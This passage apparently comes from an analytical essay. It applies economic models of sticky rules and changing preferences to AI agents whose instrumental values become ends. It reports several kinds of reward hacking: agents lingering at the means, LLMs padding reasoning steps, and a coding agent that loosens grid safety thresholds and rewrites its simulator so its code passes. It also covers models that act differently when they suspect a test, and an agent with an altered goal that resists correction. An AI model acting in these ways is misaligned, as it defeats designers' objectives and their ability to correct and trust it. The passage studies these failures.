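
The last group matters because language models may pick up keys anyway, as GPT-OSS-20B did in 17% of runs when no door needed one. With 400 runs, the standard error of such a rate is about 2 percentage points, so the experiment could detect fairly small differences between groups. The group with rewarded keys serves the same purpose as the models with known targets in the work on graders. If even the models rewarded for keys did not give up a coin for a key that opens nothing, the test would be too insensitive to rely on.

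In the test, the experimenter would tell the model in one sentence that the key opens nothing, then vary the value of the coin, using coins the model had learned to tell apart in training. The most valuable coin the model gives up for the key measures the strength of the pull. For example, an agent that gives up coins worth up to 0.18 would have a degree of conflation β of 0.2, since a useless key is worth 0.9β to it.

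A model that wants only chests could behave the same way if it doubts that the key has stopped working. If it thinks there is a chance q that the key still works, the key is worth 0.9q to it, so a 10% chance would justify giving up coins worth up to 0.09. The experimenter should therefore measure doubt separately, for instance by letting the model bet on whether the chest will open, and count only the coins it gives up beyond what its doubt justifies. Training the model on invented documents like those of Højmark and colleagues might convince it more thoroughly than a sentence in its instructions, but it would also change the weights, and perhaps what the model wants. So a sentence is safer for the main test, and the documents could serve as a check.

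Each model should face the choice under several limits on how long it can reason. If a stale valuation is responsible, the amount a model gives up for a key should fall towards the level that doubt explains as the model reasons for longer. If the model now values keys for their own sake, the amount should level off above that. It could also level off because the model is bad at replanning, so the experimenter should check that the same model takes another route when a familiar corridor is blocked. If a model never reconsiders the key unprompted, the experimenter would ask it to work out what the key is worth before choosing.

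A model might also infer that it is being tested and leave the key because it predicts that the experimenters would approve. Højmark and colleagues saw models treat a conflict between grader and user as a test and choose accordingly. Mixing the critical mazes in with many ordinary ones would make this less likely, and reading the model's reasoning would catch some of the remaining cases.

Comparing the first two groups would test the conjecture that a check weakens when it isn't used. If it does, models trained with reliable keys should give up more for useless keys than models that have practised with signposted failures. The difference should also grow if training continues long after both groups have mastered the maze.

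## The cost of an outdated rule and of an altered goal

An experiment could show that an agent wants keys for their own sake without showing how much harm this does. One way to measure the harm is to score the agent by the original objective (in the maze, the reward from chests and coins) and compare its loss with the loss from an outdated rule. How long each error lasts also matters, but this comparison covers only the loss per decision. The two errors cause equal losses in some problems, but in others a slight change in what the agent wants leads it to the worst behaviour available.

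### Small errors near a smooth optimum

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in 1985 that people can lose very little by following a slightly wrong rule. Jones and Stock (1987) give their definition in *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations*, where behaviour is "near rational" if the loss from not optimising after a shock is second order in the size of the shock. For small shocks, the loss shrinks with the square of the shock's size, so a shock a tenth as large causes a loss a hundredth as large.

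The result takes two lines to derive. Let u(x) be the original objective, x* the best choice and d the agent's error. At a smooth peak the slope u′(x*) is zero, so

u(x* + d) ≈ u(x*) + u′(x*)d + u″(x*)d²/2

loss ≈ |u″(x*)|d²/2

where u″ measures how sharply the curve bends at its peak.

If utility is u = −(x − 10)²/2, the best choice is 10 and |u″| is 1. An outdated rule that gives 10.1 lowers utility by 0.005, and one that gives 10.2 lowers it by 0.02. This helps explain why rules stay out of date. If working out a new rule lowers utility by 0.02, the agent is better off keeping the old one whenever its error is smaller than 0.2. Cutting the utility lost in revision to a quarter, or 0.005, would only halve the tolerated error, to 0.1.

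Now suppose that the agent's goal has changed, and it maximises

u(x) + βh(x)

where h is something it once wanted only as a means and β is the weight it now gives h for its own sake. At its new best choice, u′(x) + βh′(x) = 0. Near x*, that puts its error d at about βh′/|u″|, and the loss formula then gives

loss ≈ β²h′²/(2|u″|)

A slightly altered goal can be nearly harmless. With h = x and β = 0.1, the agent picks 10.1 and loses 0.005, exactly as much as the agent with the stale rule. The same holds for the shop that had grown attached to its old price. With an attachment of 0.25, it charged 11.50 when the best price was 12, and lost 0.25. With an attachment of 0.025, it would charge 11.95 and lose only 0.0025.

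A flatter peak affects the two errors differently. Suppose u bends only a hundredth as much, so that u = −0.01(x − 10)²/2. A stale rule that is off by 0.1 then lowers u by 0.00005, but the agent that likes x for its own sake raises x to 20 and lowers u by 0.5. Flattening the peak reduces the loss from an error of a given size, but it also makes this agent's error larger. The agent keeps raising x until a further increase would lose it as much as it gains, and on a flatter curve that point is farther from 10.

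Also, the loss is second order only when measured by the function the agent was close to maximising. In Jones and Stock's model, some firms respond to higher demand by hiring enough people to meet it, without working out the most profitable number. This pushes up wages, so the other firms cut back, but total employment and output still rise. The firms following the rule lose profit in proportion to the square of the shock, while employment changes in proportion to the shock. Similarly, an altered goal that hardly changes how well the original objective is met could have sizeable effects on things the objective leaves out.

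### An agent that stays with the means

The calculation assumes that a slightly different goal leads to a slightly different choice. This assumption often fails because some choices have no intermediate options, as when an agent at a fork can only go left or right. Marklund and colleagues constructed an example in which a small change of goal makes the agent switch from the best policy to the worst.

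The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal (the means) with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal (the end) with a large reward, M. In the common state and at the means, the agent can choose to stay or move. Moving from the common state succeeds with a small probability, ε, at each step, and takes the agent to the means. Moving from the means always leads to the end, and the agent always returns from the end to the common state. The agent is like someone who waits a long time for a key, loses 1 by picking it up, opens a chest and goes back to waiting.

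The original objective is the long-run average reward per step. Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. The wait then takes 100 steps on average, so a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the most any policy can earn. The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

If the agent counts each step at the means as worth 1 instead of −1, and is otherwise unchanged, then by its own standard staying there earns 1 per step, while cycling earns (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21. It therefore stays, earning −1 per step for ever by the original objective. It still values the end twenty times as much as the means, but it can reach the end only once every 102 steps, while it can be at the means on every step.

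The switch from cycling to staying is abrupt. An agent that values the means at p stays when p is greater than (p + 20)/102, or above about 0.198. An agent that values the means at 0.19 therefore keeps cycling and loses nothing, while one that values the means at 0.20 stays and loses 1.19 per step.

### How little conflation it takes

Marklund and colleagues state their general result in terms of β, the degree of conflation, which is the weight on value in a goal that mixes reward with value. Because they study long-run averages, their value function V* measures how much more total reward the agent can expect from a given state than it would earn at its average rate. With the numbers above, the means has a value of 18.6 and the end 19.8, relative to the common state. A proxy (a substitute for the true reward) that gives 0, 1 and 20 in the three states has a β of about 0.10.

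Theorem 1 takes any minimum degree of conflation above zero, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises such a proxy earns a true reward of −1 per step. The proof shows that it is enough for ε to be below β/3 and M above 9/β². For a β of 0.1 that would require M to be above 900, but these limits are very cautious. With M at 20 and ε at 0.01, the agent already switches at a β of 0.061. When M is large and ε small, the switching point is roughly

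1/M + ε

so with M at 1,000 and ε at 0.001, a β of about 0.002 is enough. The more valuable the end, the less the agent has to confuse it with the means.

| β | Loss in the smooth example | Loss per step with three states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.0018 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.00245 | 1.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 1.19 |

(In the smooth example β is an added weight and not a share of the total, which makes little difference when it is small. The units of the two losses are not comparable, but the way each one grows is.)

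Marklund and colleagues explain the jump geometrically. A policy determines what share of its time the agent spends in each state, and the average reward is the sum of these shares multiplied by the rewards. This sum is linear in the shares, so it lacks the curvature that would make the loss from small errors negligible, and its maximum lies at a corner of the set of possible shares. Here the set has three corners: the agent can spend all its time in the common state, spend all of it at the means, or cycle, which puts 98% of its time in the common state and about 1% in each of the others. As its goal changes, the agent stays at one corner until another becomes better, then moves all the way to that one.

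In this example, a mistaken belief about the end does less damage than an altered goal. If an agent with the original goal wrongly believes that the end is worth only 0.5, the trip no longer seems worth its cost of 1. The agent therefore waits in the common state, where it earns 0 and forgoes 0.19 per step. It would not wait at the means, because it knows that this costs 1 per step. An agent with the altered goal loses more than six times as much. A stale belief could do as much damage only if it were about the means itself, for instance if being there used to be rewarding and the agent believed it still was.

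### What makes the example possible

The example depends on two features of the environment. First, the agent cannot visit the high-reward state often. If ε were 1, a cycle would take three steps and earn the altered agent 7 per step by its own standard, so it would not settle for 1 per step. Second, the agent can often visit a high-value state where the reward is well below average. If the means always led straight to the end, the altered agent could not linger there and would earn as much as any other agent.

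The second feature matters for a learned agent. If the agent trains in a version where it cannot stay at the means, a β of 0.1 does not lower its reward, so training does nothing to reduce β. If someone later makes staying possible, the agent's policy goes from the best to the worst. Had staying been possible during training, the agent would have earned −1 for each step it stayed, and training would have discouraged staying. The danger is greatest when an agent can stay at the means in ways it could not, or did not, during training.

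Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 covers only their example and leave a more general theorem to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

The real cases that Marklund and colleagues cite are less exact. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and others, agents played Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key, and finishing the level ends the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, another agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped at the suspect and missed, which suggests to Marklund and colleagues that the learned reward also wrongly rewarded near misses.

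They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. In treatment, patients resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. A cured patient stops coming, so a therapist that valued each short abstention for its own sake might keep asking for one-minute abstentions forever.

### A person's valuations mistaken for ends

In the Atari games, the means became an end on the way from the person to the agent. Theorems 2 and 3 describe how this can happen. An AI system watches a person choose between short stretches of behaviour and tries to infer what the person finds rewarding. Marklund and colleagues assume that the person judges a stretch by the rewards along the way plus the value of the state in which it ends:

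r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V*(s_T)

A common method for learning from such choices assumes that people count only the rewards. Suppose the person compares two single steps from the common state, one that reaches the means and one that goes nowhere. She prefers the first by 18.6 because it brings her closer to the end. The method attributes this preference to reward, so it estimates that she enjoys being at the means.

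Theorem 2 assumes unlimited data and comparisons between single steps that start from the same state. If those comparisons connect all the states, directly or through a chain, then the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. According to Theorem 3, an agent that maximises this learned reward in the three-state example earns −1 per step for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that

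M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

M only has to exceed 1.01 when ε is 0.01, and 2.33 when ε is 0.5. When conflation is complete, the end doesn't have to be very valuable or hard to revisit. If the person compares longer stretches, the method recovers some mixture of reward and value instead.

If the person in this account were acting herself, she would pass through the means and go on to the end, so she has not confused anything. The error comes from the method's assumption about how she chooses. A method with a better model of her foresight could reduce it, though Marklund and colleagues suspect that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult. A trained agent with an altered goal, by contrast, would have turned its own stored valuations into ends, possibly under a reward that was correct all along. Theorem 1 applies to both cases because it concerns only what the agent maximises.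 Theorems 2 and 3 are about learning from people and provide no evidence that an agent's own valuations turn into ends.

### Paying for progress

In the three-state example, storing a high value for the means does no harm as long as the agent uses that value as a forecast. At the means, staying leads to a state worth 18.6 and moving leads to one worth 19.8, so the agent moves. The harm comes when the agent treats the 18.6 as a reward it receives again at every step.

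Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add stored values to the reward safely. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. Each time the agent goes from a state s to a state s′, add to its reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that the best policies with this bonus are exactly the best policies without it, whatever Φ is. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along a path that starts at s₀:

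[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's total reward from a given start changes by the same amount. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) points out that this holds for every policy, not just the best one. Nearly optimal policies therefore remain nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards except rescaling could make a worse policy look best.

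In the three-state example, raising the reward at the means from −1 to 1 adds 2 for every step the agent spends there. To reward progress instead, we can set Φ to 2 at the means and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 1 because the example uses long-run averages. The agent then gets an extra 2 when it arrives at the means, nothing extra for staying, and −2 when it leaves. A full cycle still earns 19 and staying at the means still earns −1 per step, so the agent cycles.

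This works even if Φ is the full value function. The agent then gets 18.6 for reaching the means and another 1.2 for reaching the end, and loses 19.8 when it returns to the common state. This choice of Φ also makes learning easier. Every action of the best policy earns an average reward of 0.19 immediately, while staying at the means earns −1, so the agent can tell which is better before it reaches the end. Approximations can lose this benefit. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bradley Knox and others of a closely related reward, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one. The exact reward preserves the best policy, but agents did poorly with learned approximations of it.

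Klassen describes an agent that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded in 1998 for riding a bicycle towards a goal. They did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified version, every move has a penalty of 1 and a move towards the goal has a bonus of 3, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forwards and back. If moving back also has an extra penalty of 3, the agent loses 2 on the round trip, as it would with no bonus.

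Another option is to reward the agent only once, when it first reaches the means. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that the agent cannot collect such a bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which path it prefers. With a bonus of 2 on arrival, cycling is still the best policy in the three-state example. In the maze, though, a bonus of 0.4 for picking up a key would send the agent to a useless key instead of a coin worth 0.3. It would lose only 0.3 in that run, whereas an agent that lingers loses more with every step. The agents in the keys experiments that came closest to lingering spent the rest of a level reaching for keys on display.

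Designers use bonuses that carry no guarantee because these bonuses can help a great deal. Wang and colleagues' agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid. They succeeded in 2.3% of runs without bonuses, and in 97.6% with bonuses that a language model had written and then revised after trial runs.

### A first guess or a lasting want

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares two learners that store a value for each action in each state. One receives Ng and colleagues' bonus, based on Φ. The other receives no bonus but starts with Φ added to its stored values. Wiewiora proves that the same experiences change both learners' values by the same amounts. The two learners also choose each action with the same probability, as long as their choices depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions.

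Adding an old valuation to the reward in the safe way is therefore equivalent to using it as a first guess. A stale valuation is such a guess, since the agent starts from an old number that experience can correct. An altered goal is like the bonus for every step at the means, which experience cannot correct because it is part of what the agent is trying to get.

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how soon the agent finds it. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad Φ can slow learning arbitrarily and steer exploration away from useful places. Wiewiora makes the same point about first guesses. If they are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If developers freeze the agent's weights before then, a bad first guess could do as much harm as a bad goal.

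If runs end, the potential must also be zero in every final state, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). Suppose holding a key has a potential of 0.9 in the maze, γ is 0.9, and the locks have changed. The agent gets 0.81 for picking up the key. If the potential drops to zero when the run ends at the shut chest, the agent loses 0.9 one step later. That loss is worth 0.81 at the fork, so it cancels the bonus and the agent prefers the coin, which is worth 0.27 there. But if the designer forgets this rule and the potential is still 0.9 when the run ends, the agent keeps a bonus worth 0.73 at the fork and goes for the useless key.

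### Rewarding steps of reasoning

Language models have made the three-state agent's mistake in training. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, it solved 30.6% of the problems in a standard test. When they added a second model's score for each reasoning step, accuracy fell to 11.2%, below the model's 24.9% before this training. It had learned to pad its solutions with useless steps, some only a single word or an emoji, and in one solution the step "nothing" scored 0.13.

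Both of Marklund and colleagues' conditions hold here. A model can give the correct answer only once per problem, but it can add easy steps indefinitely. Even a score of 0.13 is enough if the model can collect it repeatedly.

Gao and colleagues also tried rewarding the model with the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. These differences add up to the score of the first step, however many steps follow, and accuracy returned to 30.7%. This reward is close to Ng and colleagues' bonus but not identical, because the model can still gain a little by choosing a first step that scores well. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which a model rewarded with the sum of the scores kept thinking and never solved the problem. The paper replaces the sum with a minimum, so that extra steps cannot raise the reward.

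Some developers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Tev* (2026) describes training agents on long tasks with a reward for each change in a measure of progress, which reaches 1 exactly when the finished work passes its final check. The measure does not return to zero at the end, so an agent that fails gets credit for the progress it made. This helps it learn from tasks it cannot yet complete, and any attempt that passes still scores higher than any that fails.

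That ranking of attempts does not settle what an agent should do when it is unsure of the result. Suppose it can either stop with a progress reward of 0.9, just short of passing, or take a risk that gives it an even chance of passing and otherwise leaves it at 0.2. The risk has an average reward of 0.6, so an agent that maximises the progress reward stops at 0.9 and never passes. Under the original objective, which counts only passing, it gives up a 50% chance of success and gains nothing.

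## Which predictions survive when utility can change

An agent that stops at a progress reward of 0.9 scores well on that reward and badly on the original objective. Economists who study sticky behaviour don't need to distinguish between two such standards, because each agent in their models has one utility function that both guides its choices and is used to evaluate them. When the two standards can differ, a prediction may still hold, hold only by the agent's current values, or fail. Economists have rarely examined which of these happens, so most of the conclusions below are derived from their models rather than taken from published results.

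### Attention rises with the stakes

An inattentive agent looks harder when more depends on what it finds. For any two actions a and b that the agent sometimes takes, Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, gives the standard model's version of this as

P(s | a)/P(s | b) = exp([u(a, s) − u(b, s)]/λ)

where P(s | a) is the probability that the state is s when the agent chooses a, and λ is again the price of information. The larger the payoff difference, the more sharply the agent's choices separate one state from another.

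The u in this formula is the agent's current utility function. If every available action gives the same payoff in two states, the agent chooses each action with the same probability in both, because telling the states apart takes effort and would not improve its payoff. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, makes a similar assumption. The prediction therefore depends on the agent's current values, and the agent may not notice a change that matters only to the original objective.

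Suppose again that keys in the maze work half the time and that λ is 0.3. An agent that wants only chests and coins goes left 48% of the time when keys are useless. Now suppose the agent also values a key at 0.1 in itself. Going left is then worth 0.7 more than going right when keys work and 0.2 less when they don't. Under the logit rule, this agent goes left 95% of the time when keys are useless, and it gathers less than a tenth as much information about the locks as the first agent.

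Yet this agent would pass the separating test, because 0.1 is less than the coin's 0.3. It only rarely finds it worthwhile to check the locks for itself. An experimenter who wants to detect likings this weak should therefore add a version of the test in which the agent has to discover the change on its own.

A liking for keys can give an agent more or less reason to pay attention, depending on what it already believes. If two agents think keys work half the time, certainty about the locks is worth 0.15 to the one that wants only chests and coins and 0.10 to the one that likes keys. If both think keys work only 20% of the time, certainty is worth 0.12 to the first and 0.14 to the second, because the liking gives a pessimist more reason to check whether the left path is worth taking. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) counts one agent as valuing information more than another only if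 it gains more from information whatever it believed beforehand, so neither agent qualifies.

Raising the stakes helps only if the agent cares about what has become more valuable. If chests and coins become ten times as valuable to the agent with a liking of 0.1, it goes left less than one time in ten thousand when keys are useless. But an agent that has stopped wanting chests, and wants only keys and coins, has no reason to inspect the locks, however much its designers value the chests.

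Real agents may also notice differences that don't affect their payoffs. According to *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019), experiments by Dean and Neligh show that in many settings people behave differently in states with identical payoffs, contrary to the standard model. Some differences are easy to see, so an agent that doesn't care about chests might still notice that someone had painted all the locks red, though it would have no reason to act on it.

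### Cheaper information improves the choice

Suppose an agent has to open one of two boxes. One holds a prize, for which the original objective pays 1, and the other holds a useless key, for which it pays nothing. A coin toss decides which is which, and the agent can look before it chooses. Its goal has changed, so it now values the prize at 0.8 and the key at 1. By the logit rule, it takes the prize with probability

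1/(1 + exp(0.2/λ))

The altered agent takes the prize 45% of the time when λ is 1 and 12% of the time when λ is 0.1. An agent with the original goal would take it 73% of the time when λ is 1 and more than 99.9% of the time when λ is 0.1. Lowering λ makes information easier to get, which benefits the altered agent by its current values because it gets the key more often. By the original objective, the agent does worse as λ falls. It would do better than at either value of λ if it could not look at all, because it would then find the prize half the time.

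If the agent uses more thinking to work out which box holds the key, the effect is the same as making the boxes easier to search. The economic prediction assumes that the agent uses its better knowledge to pursue what the observer is measuring.

The reversal happens only if the altered goal ranks the two boxes in the wrong order. If the agent valued the key at 0.6, making information easier to get would raise its chance of taking the prize from 55% to 88%. Joar Skalse and others call a substitute objective "hackable" if it ranks some worse policy above a better one, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this does not determine whether the policy an agent adopts is harmful or beneficial.

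With more boxes, making information easier to get can help at first and hurt later. Suppose one of ten boxes holds the prize, one holds the key and the other eight are empty, and an empty box is worth 0 to everyone.

| Price of information, λ | Takes the prize | Takes the key |
|---|---|---|
| Too high to look | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 17% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 98% |

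A little information helps the agent avoid the empty boxes, which serves both goals. With a lot of information, the agent can also tell the prize from the key, and it takes the key.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They compare an agent that optimises a flawed objective with the best policy anyone could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or the true objective. However few bits of information the designers convey about what they want, some flawed objective lets a moderately capable agent beat that uninformed policy. (The proof requires that some of the best uninformed policies would turn out better than others.)

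A highly capable agent is another matter. For its performance to stay above a chosen safety level, the objective it pursues must carry at least

D/p

bits of information about the true one. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest, and D measures how far the safety level lies above what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. Suppose that the safety level is 0.5 and that an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, with an allowance for chance. D is then 2.3 bits, and if p is one in a million, the objective must carry at least 2.3 million bits.

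Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulations. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent that acted at random would probably never get a software change accepted.

The theorem applies better to an arbitrary flaw in an agent's objective than to a liking for something once valued only as a means. In its basic form, it assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, though a second version allows for groups of outcomes with the same value. A liking for keys that grew out of their usefulness may carry much information about the original objective, so the theorem does not show that this liking would end in catastrophe.

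The logit rule also describes a common way of training language models. As Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, explains, developers raise a model's average reward but subtract λ for each unit by which it diverges from the model they started with. The trained model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward/λ)

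The ten boxes could stand for ten equally likely answers, with a reward of 0.8 for the good one, 1 for a flattering one and 0 for the rest. The table then shows what happens as developers train harder, which lowers λ. Here λ limits how far training changes the model and does not measure attention. Gans proves that this training never lowers quality if the reward equals quality, but that a spurious component of the reward can dominate as λ falls. The result depends on what training rewards, not on the model's own preferences.

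Experiments with flawed rewards have found the same reversal. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports that in 2022 Pan and others found that more capable agents earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and that true reward fell suddenly beyond some level of capability. To limit the damage, developers keep a model close to its starting point or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both measures as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment. If so, difficulty in acquiring information, which only causes mistakes in the economic models, can protect the original objective from an agent that no longer shares it.

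### Behaviour returns to the old optimum after a shock

In the sticky-price models, a firm's behaviour eventually recovers from a temporary shock because the best price does not depend on what the firm charged before. It does not fully recover if the shock changes what the firm wants. Suppose the best price rises from 10 to 12 for a few years and then falls back to 10. If the firm has become attached to charging 12 and gives that price a weight of 0.25, its preferred price is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 12 = 10.50, and it charges that permanently.

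Some altered goals do let behaviour recover. If the shop is always attached to its last price and does not look ahead, its price falls to 10.50, then 10.13, then 10.03. With a weight of 0.75 instead, the gap shrinks by a quarter each time, exactly as the average price gap does in Calvo's model when a quarter of firms reset their prices. Distinguishing the two would require data on single shops rather than national prices, because Calvo's firms either jump all the way to the new price or stay put, while the attached shops all move a little every quarter.

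Fixed-utility predictions are less robust when people choose between separate options. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker holds that people generally value their present situation more than they would if they were in another. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) illustrates this with someone choosing between Berlin and Paris. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna values life in Paris at 10 and in Berlin at 9, plus 2 for whichever city she is used to. She lives in Paris until a temporary job makes Berlin worth 5 more. She moves, since Berlin is now worth 14 to her and Paris 12. When the job ends, she is used to Berlin, so she values it at 11 and Paris at 10, and she stays. She knows all the facts and is free to leave. If the extra 2 had always applied to Paris, she would have gone back.

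### More information never hurts the decision maker

According to David Blackwell's theorem, as stated in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019), one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision maker, whatever her preferences and the decision she faces, exactly when the second source is a garbling of the first. A garbling is a version with noise added, such as a blurred copy of a photograph. Free information therefore never makes a decision maker worse off on average, because having no information is a garbling of every source.

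Gans gives a short proof for the case of two states. Let q be the probability that keys work. Going left is worth 0.9q and going right is worth 0.3, so the value of the decision is

V(q) = max(0.9q, 0.3)

Each option's worth is a straight line in q, so the worth of the best option is convex in q, meaning that its graph bends only upwards. Information can move the agent's belief up or down but leaves its average unchanged, and spreading out the belief in this way cannot lower the average of a convex function. At q = 0.5, the decision is worth 0.45 without information and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 with certain knowledge.

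The assumption of a single utility function is in the "max", which requires the agent to choose the option that is best by the same function that measures the result. An agent whose goal has changed still meets this requirement if the result is measured by its current values. Blackwell's conclusion therefore holds by those values, provided that the information does not itself change what the agent wants. Whoever set the original objective gets the payoff of the option the agent picks, which may not be the highest available by that objective.

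*Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives an example with a principal, who decides what an agent will know, and an agent, who acts. Two states are equally likely. In rescaled numbers, the payoffs are:

| Action | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action, either state | 1 | 0 |
| Other action, state 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Other action, state 2 | 0 | −1 |

Without information, both actions are worth 0 to the agent on average, and it takes the safe one, which gives the principal 1. With full information, the agent takes the other action in state 1 and the safe one in state 2, so the principal gets 0 on average. The example depends on the agent breaking a tie in the principal's favour, but changing the agent's loss in state 2 from −1 to −1.1 would remove the tie without changing the principal's payoffs.

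Economists already knew that Blackwell's theorem applies only to a single decision maker. In a game from *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020), a player who thinks a state has probability 0.5 expects a payoff of 1. If she first runs a weak test that moves her belief to 0.49 or 0.51, she expects only 0.775 on average, because the other player adapts what he communicates to what she already knows. A changed goal causes a similar problem even when only one player chooses, because the person who set the objective still has an interest in the result.

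This matters in practice for personal AI agents, because people give them private information. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for an agent that recommends more expensive products to users it infers to be wealthy, even when they ask it not to. The term is deliberately defined without reference to the agent's intentions. An agent might have learned to associate wealth with expensive products without wanting anybody to spend more, so this behaviour doesn't prove that its goal has changed. Whether or not the goal has changed, the user might be better off telling the agent less.

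Informing an agent can be worthwhile even if its values differ from one's own. Someone in the maze who thinks keys work half the time can expect 0.45 if she chooses for herself. If she leaves the choice to an agent that knows the locks and places an extra value of 0.1 on keys, she can expect 0.60, because the agent takes the coin whenever keys are useless. If the extra value is 0.4, she can expect 0.45, the same as choosing for herself. With the two boxes, however, she would get nothing from a fully informed agent and 0.50 by choosing at random.

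Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, draw the same contrast in general terms. They show that a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision to an agent only if she would agree with its ranking of any two actions after learning what it believes and wants. Handing over particular decisions requires much less agreement. For example, people sensibly use financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, which they acknowledge real AI systems may not do.

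### Familiar situations get little fresh reasoning

In Ilut and Valchev's model of costly reasoning, whether an agent thinks again depends on how much it has already thought about similar situations, not on what it wants, so this prediction still holds when utility changes. But utility defines the right answer, so after a change of goal, the agent still remembers answers it worked out for the old one.

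Out of habit, an agent can keep acting on its original objective after it has stopped caring about it. Suppose a shop remembers that the best price is 12, which is still right under the original objective, but the best price under its new goal is 8. The cost of thinking, κ, is 0.25, and the shop's first guess is 12 in every situation. In a familiar situation, it charges 12 without thinking. In a fairly similar one, where the variance of its guess is 0.39, it gives fresh thinking a weight of 0.36 and charges 10.56 on average. In a less familiar one, where the variance is 1, the weight is 0.75 and the average price is 9.

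In the original model, unfamiliar situations prompt an agent to correct its mistakes. In the shop example, they prompt it to depart from the original objective, so developers who tested only familiar cases would find nothing wrong. In the maze, the old habit of going left and a new preference for keys both lead to the useless key, and an unfamiliar layout would reveal less than unfamiliar cases do in the shop.

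All this assumes that the agent does not realise its goal has changed. If it did, it would have reason to distrust every stored answer and work each one out again. Behaviour also tends to be steadier when information is hard to obtain. In Engh's model, an agent that finds it hard to learn about its circumstances falls back on what it usually does, and one that finds it hard to identify the options tends towards whatever is most common.

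### An agent welcomes the correction of its errors

A stale agent that fetches useless keys loses 0.3 a run by its own standard. It should accept an offer to refresh its valuation, even if it has to give up any amount less than 0.3 a run in exchange. This follows from fixed utility, because an error then lowers the agent's own utility.

An agent that values keys at 0.4 should still welcome the correction of factual mistakes, such as a wrong belief about where the keys are. The prediction that it will welcome correction fails when the change is to its goals, such as removing its liking for keys. After that change, the agent would take a coin worth 0.3 instead of a key it currently values at 0.4, so by its current values it would lose 0.1 per run. Its designers would gain 0.3 per run, but the agent has no reason to count their gain.

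The designers might be able to get the agent's consent by promising it slightly more than one useless key every four runs. That would make up for its loss, and the designers don't need the keys themselves. But the agent would have to trust the designers, because after the correction it would no longer care whether they kept the promise.

Some agents would accept a change of goal without payment. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes would welcome a treatment that removed the craving, and an agent that wanted above all to serve its designers' objective would give up its liking for keys if it interfered. An agent's statements after the change are poor evidence of whether it was right to accept. If it no longer likes keys, it will be content without them, just as Anna is content in Berlin.

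### Judging welfare when tastes change

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's own preferences, but Anna prefers Paris when she is used to Paris and Berlin when she is used to Berlin. People like her have no designer whose objective could settle which preference to use. Von Weizsäcker compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He suspects that this is why economists have held so firmly to the assumption of fixed tastes.

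He proposes that preferences can still serve as a measure if they change in a regular way. He calls preferences adaptive if anyone who prefers y to x while used to x still prefers y to x once she is used to y. Fixed preferences are a special case. He then looks for sequences of changes in which the person prefers each step at the time she takes it.

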